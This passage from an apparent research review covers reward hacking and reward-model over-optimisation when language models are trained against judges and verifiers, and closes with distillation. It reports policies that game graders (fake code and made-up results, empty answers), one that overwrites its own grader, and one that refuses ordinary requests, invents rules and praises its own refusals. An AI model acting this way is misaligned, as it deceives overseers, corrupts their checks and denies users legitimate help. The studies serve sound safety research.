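Random errors are less dangerous because the policy cannot learn to cause them. They only scale the expected update by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy should therefore rise more slowly when that difference is positive and fall when it is negative. Rad and colleagues confirmed this by flipping verdicts at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. But training budgets are limited, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* reports final scores for runs where the two rates differed by 0.3: 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

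*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* planted grading errors that a policy could learn to trigger. Its grader for an arithmetic task accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, as well as every right answer. When the word was a polite opening, the policy learned to add it to mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was associated with programming, the policy learned to write imitation code and make up the result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an exact grader. The outcome depended on how often the policy already used the word and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rare words that tended to appear in wrong answers usually died out, because using them had no advantage over answering correctly.

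The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. When the grader accepted any number within a certain distance of the correct one, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, it made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

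Policies do not always learn to exploit an evaluator's naturally occurring errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined unit tests that let through some incorrect programs. Across three model families, training did not increase the share of rewarded programs that were wrong, and in one family that share fell slightly. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of 250 tasks would remove about half of the errors. An incorrect program that passes one task's tests usually won't pass another's, which may explain why the policies did not learn a general way to exploit the tests.

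### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how far a policy can safely optimise against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

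Both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning produced curves that rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The coefficient α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and the score returns to zero at *d* = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

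Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Both best-of-*n* coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all the sizes, while β fell as the reward model grew. The peak of that curve is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a modest drop in β can move it to a much larger $d$. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Policy size had little effect on where the peak occurred, though the researchers tested only two sizes.

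More preference data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data improved results substantially, but repeating the same data four times gave no improvement. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. If so, a reward model's parameter count matters mainly because it affects accuracy.

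Gao and colleagues also consider why the true score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in true reward, so the true reward still rises. Some other kind of error must therefore cause the fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but not at the lengths a policy reaches by optimising for length.

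*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model also over-optimise, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits them too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a policy trained on *M* comparisons can gain at most

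$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *K* is the KL divergence it may spend and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy cannot raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. At *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested that dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log *M*, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The researchers reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same law.

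### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before it answers. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others learned to write out reasoning like the gold judge's before scoring. They then used the smaller judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions.

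Every policy trained with a direct judge ended up severely reward hacking. Its own judge gave it nearly perfect scores while its scores from the gold judge fell. Larger direct judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly until around step 700 to 1,000 and then quickly.

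The gap between the two kinds of judge would have been hard to predict from their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in policy training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, direct, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
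| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell |

The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned high gold scores without giving good answers. The researchers read its outputs and found the same strategy in more than 100 examples. The policy refused an ordinary request, made up a rule against it and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge failed to detect this strategy even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. Another judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's answers to those of a standard baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public chat benchmark.

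Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might break down once policies could actively manipulate an overseer, and this case comes close to that. It also exposes a weakness in the gold-model method, because a rising gold score is evidence of better answers only while the policy has not found something the gold judge also overrates. A judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, and any exploit that works on the copy would then be likely to work on the original. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning traces led to ordinary reward hacking.

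Longer reasoning by an 8B judge led to policies that the gold judge scored higher on average, with about 980 tokens before each score working better than about 200 or 43. The highest of the gold judge's scores came partly from exploits, so this comparison doesn't show how much the policies' real quality improved.

### Accurate verifiers that policies still exploited

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because researchers can check the mistakes of a *verifier*, a judge that compares an answer with a reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, started with rule-based verifiers, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of right ones, usually because the format was unfamiliar. They then added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck every answer that the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this combination averaged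 57.3 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone.

They next fine-tuned the small verifier. On answers the rules had rejected, this raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of right answers it recognised, from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training iterations with the improved verifier, the proxy reward rose sharply, while the score from GPT-4o, the reference judge, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit nearly empty or meaningless answers. Even the policy's best checkpoint averaged only 55.6.

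Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of misleading answer on a range of verifiers to find out how common such weaknesses were. One kind fooled their own verifier 21.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 35.0% after. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but their training mattered too. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is specialized for mathematics, accepted 12.0% of the misleading answers on average, while the general model of the same size accepted 1.2%.

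Fine-tuning isn't always harmful. xVerify-3B, a verifier fine-tuned to give its verdict without written reasoning, resisted nearly all the misleading answers. When it supplied the reward for training a policy, its scores stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

In contrast, Liu and colleagues' direct judges fared worst, possibly because the tasks were different. xVerify only has to decide whether a short answer matches a reference answer, while Liu and colleagues' judges had to assess open-ended writing without a reference. Checking a match may need little reasoning, so omitting the reasoning removes a weakness with little downside. On open-ended tasks, a direct judge may rely more on superficial features that a policy can imitate.

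The untrained 1.5B verifier was also easy to fool in the tests, yet the policy did not exploit it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. The absence of reward hacking in a run may therefore be due to a weak policy rather than a robust verifier, and a stronger policy could exploit the same verifier.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several overseers. If five judges each have an independent 10% chance of accepting a certain bad answer, a majority of them accept it less than 1% of the time. If all five share the same weakness, a majority vote is no better than a single judge at rejecting answers that exploit it.

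Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how independent reward models are. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased these disagreements because it moved the policy towards answers that the reward model it was trained against happened to overrate.

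Because of that variety, combining five reward models worked better than using one, and it worked best when the five were pretrained separately. Policies still exploited biases that every reward model in the ensemble shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, the loss of true reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the one that the biased average favours. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but with long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on grade-school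 mathematics fell, just as with a single evaluator. Language-model judges may share many of their errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

### KL penalties and early stopping

In the worked example, training with a KL penalty of weight β and no time limit ends at exactly the policy in the row where *t* = 1/β. A weight of 0.1 gives 98.9% right answers, and a weight of 1/60 gives 42.6%. The penalty stops the policy partway but does not lower the overrated answers' scores.

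In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found a penalty useful alongside ensembles, but note that it also discourages real improvements. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty did not prevent policies trained against direct judges from hacking the reward.

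The proxy reward can't show developers when to stop training, because it keeps rising after true quality peaks, both in the worked example and in Gao and colleagues' runs. KL divergence is not a reliable gauge either, since reinforcement learning reached a comparable result at a much higher value than best-of-*n* did. Developers need a measure of true quality that the policy is not training against, such as human ratings of a sample or a stronger judge, though Liu and colleagues' results suggest that even a much larger judge can miss the problem.

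Occasional exact rewards help more with some errors than others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using the exact grader on one step in ten overcame most of the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the rewarded word, but they learned to combine it with correct working.

Researchers can also train a judge to resist known exploits without making it larger. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which such training cut false acceptances during policy training from an average of 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented every collapse. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Other approaches include holding a debate before the judge decides and repeatedly retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs.

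### Exploits that carry over to new settings

An exploit learned against one judge can also work on another. The Llama policy in Liu and colleagues' study trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that scored one answer at a time, but its strategy also worked on a much larger judge, from a different developer, that compared answers in pairs.

Exploits can also pass from one model to another through training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which six models first imitated worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to hack, but their true reward only levelled off. Removing solutions that earned proxy reward without true reward stopped the models from learning to hack from them.

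Some policies can go further and alter the evaluator itself. In another experiment covered there, a coding model could overwrite the program that graded it. Its early attempts to do this failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but it later succeeded. Eventually, 99.9% of its attempts were hacks and only 1.2% of its first attempts solved the problem. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. Tampering with a grader is more serious than flattering it, but it is still a way of earning the training reward. None of these experiments tested whether the models also became more deceptive or harmful in tasks that offered no reward.

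## Whether the gap or the judge's own accuracy matters

Policies usually exploit weaker judges faster and more deeply, and there are two accounts of why. In the *gap account*, exploitation depends on the judge's strength relative to the policy's. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The model of Engels and colleagues also fits this account, since it predicts the success of oversight from a difference in Elo. In the *judge account*, exploitation depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, however able the policy is.

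If the gap between judge and model matters, a judge that is safe for one model may be unsafe for its stronger successor, so developers have to keep improving the judge. If only the judge's own accuracy matters, developers can keep using an accurate judge as models improve, but an inaccurate judge is a risk even when the model is much weaker than the judge.

### Why both judges and policies have to vary

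Let *J* be the judge's ability and *P* the policy's, on a common scale, and suppose that the number of training steps before hacking sets in is roughly

$$T = c + aJ + bP.$$

The gap account says that *b* = −*a*, so that only *J* − *P* matters. The judge account says that *b* = 0.

An experiment with several judges and one policy can estimate only *a*, which both accounts expect to be positive. Kenton and colleagues' finding that a still weaker judge led to faster hacking comes from this kind of experiment, so it fits either account. An experiment with several policies and one judge can estimate only *b*. A value near zero counts against the gap account, but a negative value is hard to interpret without knowing *a*, because stronger policies might exploit every judge faster for reasons unrelated to the gap. A crossed design varies both judges and policies, so it includes pairings with similar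 gaps but different judges, which should give similar results if the gap account is right.

### Wang's crossed experiment

Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards. Four judged both policies and the other four judged only one, giving 12 pairings with two to four runs each. Each judge answered "yes" or "no" when asked if a solution was correct, without writing any reasoning. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability of "yes".

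To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang measured the *fooled fraction*,

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate and FPR₀ its rate before training. With the 1.5B policy, the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted 22% of wrong answers at the start and 54% late in training. It could have got worse by 78 points and got worse by 32, so *h* is about 0.41.

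In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the 0.5B policy and the second for the 1.5B policy. The final fooled fraction is the average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC before training | Steps until *h* reached 0.3 | Final fooled fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 / 0.873 | 49 / 45 | 0.37 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 / – | 23 / – | 0.67 / – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 / 0.808 | 17 / 23 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
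| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 / 0.697 | 19 / 34 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 / – | 17 / – | 0.85 / – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 / 0.677 | 14 / 17 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – / 0.702 | – / 18 | – / 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 / – | 13 / – | 0.99 / – |

No pairing raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage. Accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges, falling from 33% to 2% when OLMo-2-1B judged the 0.5B policy. Wang then repeated the training with the reference answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve in the earlier runs was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Because even exact rewards produced such small gains, the experiment is a better test of how policies exploit judges than of how much useful training a judge can provide.

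The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions. In one, the policy correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. Of the 220 such answers that Wang examined, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. Slips were about as common under the 7B Qwen judge as under the 1.5B one (9 and 10 out of 40), so the policies do not seem to have learned to target the weaker judge's poor arithmetic.

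Judges with a higher initial AUC tended to be fooled less by the end. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between Wang's capability gap and the fooled fraction was −0.30, and its interval includes zero. These results suggest only weakly that the judge's own accuracy matters more than the gap, because the difference between the two correlations has an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. The two measures are hard to separate because Wang calculates the gap from the AUC and there were only two policies.

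The speed of hacking gives more direct evidence against the gap account. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B Qwen judge had over the 1.5B policy, both in parameters (6.3 times as many, against 4.9) and in capability gap (2.40 against 1.49). On the gap account, the 3B judge should therefore have taken at least as long to be fooled. Instead, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and 90 steps with the 7B judge, a ratio of 3.5. That ratio is somewhat inflated, because 0.5 is just above the level at which the 7B judge's fooled fraction settled. At a threshold of 0.3, the ratio is 2.6. In a second pair, also planned in advance, hacking was again faster with the larger gap, taking 19 steps against 37.

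These pairs are evidence that the gap isn't the only cause, but they don't establish that the judge's own accuracy is what matters. In both pairs, the smaller policy has the larger gap, so something about that policy could have sped up the hacking.

Only one judge was smaller than its policy, the case most relevant to the gap account. Wang first tried Qwen2.5-0.5B, from the policy's own family, but its AUC of 0.581 was below the experiment's minimum. The replacement, Qwen3-0.6B, lasted about as long as the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge with the same policy (18 steps against 17) and ended up accepting wrong answers just as often. However, the larger judge was already accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the smaller one could hardly do worse. The smaller judge also solved problems about as well as the policy, so the pairing provides little evidence about judges that are clearly worse than their policy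 at solving problems.

### Policy size under a fixed judge

If the gap between policy and judge is what matters, a larger policy should exploit the same judge sooner. In Wang's experiment, the 1.5B policy took longer than the 0.5B policy to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 under three of the four shared judges. The clearest differences were that the larger policy reached 0.3 more slowly under the 3B Qwen judge but reached 0.5 faster under the 7B judge, after about 90 steps compared with 192.

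A larger policy could be slower to learn exploits because it fails less often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that on hard prompts, an exploit that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. More prompts are hard for a weak policy, so it may get a stronger push towards the judge's mistakes. But a policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes writes. In that study, only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 answers fell into any of 14 families of known exploits, too few for hacking to set in. A larger policy could write exploits more often but gain less from each one.

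In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of each policy's newly credited criteria that three stronger judges from different developers all rejected. This share started near 39% for every policy and rose by about 25 points. The 32B policy gave better answers than the 7B one, but just as large a share of its new credit was undeserved.

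Changing the judge made a much larger difference. When gpt-oss-120b judged the 7B policy, the undeserved share stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria, compared with 4.8% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini's initial error rate was thus about twice as high, and the undeserved share with it as judge was roughly three times as high by the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving until about step 350 and then stayed level.

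These results support the judge account more strongly than Wang's do, because the policies cover a wider range of sizes and the outcome barely changed. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, and they varied the policy's size under only one judge. The undeserved share is also only a proportion of new credit, so two policies with the same share could differ in how much false credit they collected.

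The best evidence that policy size matters comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), who trained Qwen3 policies to write stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, a judge picked one, and the update made that story more probable relative to the other. A separate 32B "gold" judge, trained to predict Reddit votes on human-written stories, rated the policies during training.

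With a 4B judge that wrote out its reasoning, the gold ratings of the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460. The 4B policy's ratings peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy's at about step 130, and both then fell. The gap account predicts this pattern. But with a 4B judge that gave its verdict directly, the 8B policy peaked at step 450 and larger policies did better throughout. The 8B policy's early peak with the reasoning judge might also mean only that larger policies learn faster per step, since that peak was the highest too. Each curve comes from a single run.

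Making a direct judge larger than the policy continued to help. With direct judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, a 4B policy's five best gold ratings averaged 1467, 1513 and 1630. The 14B judge, with 3.5 times the policy's parameters, therefore showed no sign of being too strong to learn from. Among judges that reasoned, however, the policy did slightly better with the 8B judge than with the 14B one (1488 against 1437).

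In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained GLM policies with a fixed 32B reward model and found that the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one. They suspected errors in the reward model, and the result is sometimes read as showing that strong policies become too capable for their overseers. However, the larger policies probably started from higher scores and had less left to gain, and the study measured how much policies improved, not how much they exploited the reward model. Replacing a 9B reward model with a 32B one brought modest benefits, raising a 9B policy's average over five benchmarks from 52.3 to 53.5 in one comparison.

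A policy could gain nothing from extra size until it is large enough to find a much better exploit. Neither these comparisons nor Gao and colleagues' earlier one, in which policy size made little difference, rules this out. Wang cites 2022 work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes changing their behaviour abruptly once they became capable enough.

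### Judges of the same size or accuracy

Explaining the results by the judge's own quality requires a way to measure that quality. Parameter count is a useful guide only within a model family. In each family Wang tested, the larger judge ended up less fooled. But judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families had final fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo) with the same policy.

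AUC is a better predictor but leaves a lot unexplained. It ranks those three judges correctly, but the Llama and OLMo judges differ by 0.18 in fooled fraction and only 0.013 in AUC. With the 1.5B policy, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same AUC (0.702 and 0.697), but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more completely and in about half as many steps. Wang also screened eight other measurements for a better predictor and chose the best one before testing it on three new judges. It ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly, though a random ordering of three judges would do the same one time in six.

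AUC may be an inadequate measure because it counts every misranked pair of answers equally, while training depends on which mistakes the policy can exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this by training a 4B policy against verifiers degraded in different ways and scoring every answer with an exact verifier. Errors that preserved the ranking of answers, including those of one language-model judge, did no harm. A verifier that tended to accept wrong answers reduced the true reward in every replication, and the policy exploited a second lenient verifier even more.

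Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than direct judges did at every size, but the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

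That reversal conflicts with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose policies hacked direct judges but earned high gold scores when trained with reasoning judges. The two studies differ in task, algorithm and judge training, but also in their gold judges. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned before scoring, while Raychev and colleagues' gave its verdict directly. In both studies, the higher-rated policies came from judges that worked the same way as the gold judge. Those judges may have done better partly because they shared the gold judge's preferences and mistakes. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility, and when a different 235B judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policy trained with direct judges in only 42. The stories also lost variety despite their high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line.

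### Judges that share a policy's mistakes

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy is a worse overseer than its accuracy suggests. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete agreement. Their version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

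Suppose a judge and a policy each get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and the judge accepts the policy's answer whenever it matches its own. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts 70% of the policy's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If their errors are correlated at κ = 0.5, it accepts 85% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The difference between the two rates, which sets the strength of the expected training signal, falls from 40 points to 20, even though the accuracy gap between judge and policy is zero in both cases. The shared errors are also systematic, so the policy can learn to repeat them.

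Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of that correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

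Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend holds, improving the judge and the policy together would reduce the number of errors, but the two would share more of the errors that remained. All of this evidence is correlational, and they did not use the judges' marks to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

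Wang's results suggest that belonging to the same model family matters less. All the policies there were Qwen2.5 models, yet the Qwen2.5-7B judge was much harder to fool than the Llama and OLMo judges of similar size. Its skill at mathematics may have outweighed any errors it shared with the policies. Wang also tested Llama-3.2-3B on answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges partly did, with fooled fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. A second judge from another family would therefore catch many exploits, but perhaps fewer of those that work on strong judges. Wang describes another 2026 study, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, in which errors learned through self-play did carry over to judges from other families.

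Judges unrelated to the policy can also fail in the same way. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as gpt-oss-120b, but their mix of mistakes was nearly identical. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required claim unstated or matched only the general topic. The stronger judge made these mistakes less often but still made every kind.

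### An experiment that could separate the accounts

In the sizes tested so far, a larger policy has not consistently exploited a fixed judge sooner or more deeply, whereas a better judge has usually reduced exploitation. This favors the explanation based on the judge's own accuracy, but mostly for policies that are no stronger than their judges. The two explanations also overlap, because Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy depends partly on which model wrote the answers. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. A wider gap might therefore increase exploitation by making errors harder to spot, in which case AUC measured on the policy's own answers would already include the effect.

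It is still unclear whether the gap matters once that AUC is held fixed. Testing this would require judges that are equally accurate on a given policy's answers but differ in how well they solve the problems. Researchers could make such judges by training weaker solvers specifically to judge, then pair them with at least three policies, some clearly weaker than the judges at solving and some clearly stronger. If the gap has an effect of its own, policies should exploit the judge that is the weaker solver sooner, even though the judges have the same AUC.

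The policies would also need enough room to improve that training on an exact reward produces a large gain, and Wang's policies did not have that room. Including policies and judges from at least two model families would show how much of any difference comes from shared mistakes. The researchers would have to measure the judges' AUC again during training, because two judges that start out equally accurate may not stay so once a policy adapts to them.

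## Learning from teachers stronger or weaker than the student

A learner trained to reproduce its overseer's answers has no score to exploit. Researchers call such an overseer the *teacher* and the learner the *student*. A gap in strength can still cause problems. A student may be unable to reproduce a much stronger teacher's answers, and a student that faithfully reproduces a weaker teacher's answers also reproduces its mistakes.

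### Distillation and the capacity gap

*Distillation* trains a student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible outputs, instead of on a single right answer. For a picture of a cat, a teacher might give "cat" 90%, "dog" 9% and "aeroplane" almost nothing. The small probabilities carry information about which classes resemble each other, which the bare label "cat" lacks. If the teacher gives output *i* the probability $p_T(i)$ and the student gives it $p_S(i)$, the loss is

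$$-\sum_i p_T(i)\,\log p_S(i),$$

which is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. For a language model, the outputs are the possible next tokens.

Past a certain point, a better teacher often doesn't produce a better student. In *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020) distilled larger and larger image classifiers into the same small network, ResNet14. The student's accuracy dropped once the teacher was larger than ResNet32, and its predictions moved further from the teacher's as the teacher grew. Researchers call this problem the *capacity gap*.

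In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at a rule for choosing the teacher. They pruned GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to several smaller sizes, then distilled each full model into its pruned copies. For a given student size, the student's performance rose with teacher size, levelled off and then fell. The best teacher had about 2.5 times the student's parameters, and the relationship between the student's size and the best teacher's size was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.996).

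The fit is less impressive than it looks because pruning away about 60% of the teacher worked best at every size, which necessarily makes the teacher 2.5 times as large as the student. A bigger teacher must also lose more of its weights to reach the same student size, so some of the decline may come from the pruning, although Zhang and colleagues report that the rule held under another pruning method. At a larger scale, a 3-billion-parameter student scored higher with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 teacher than with a 13-billion-parameter one on DROP, a reading test (22.5 against 18.9). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25, the student scored 28.5 with the smaller teacher and 26.8 with the larger one.

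### The teacher's loss as the unit

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) replaced the rule about size with one about *cross-entropy*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of real text. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and some teachers were smaller than their students. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should therefore produce equally good students if they reach the same cross-entropy.

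As the teacher's loss falls, the student's loss follows a U-shaped curve. The student's loss $L_S$ is the teacher's loss $L_T$ plus a shortfall:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss it would reach if it trained on real text without a teacher. The other letters are fitted constants. The shortfall shrinks as the student gets more parameters and data, and grows as the teacher improves.

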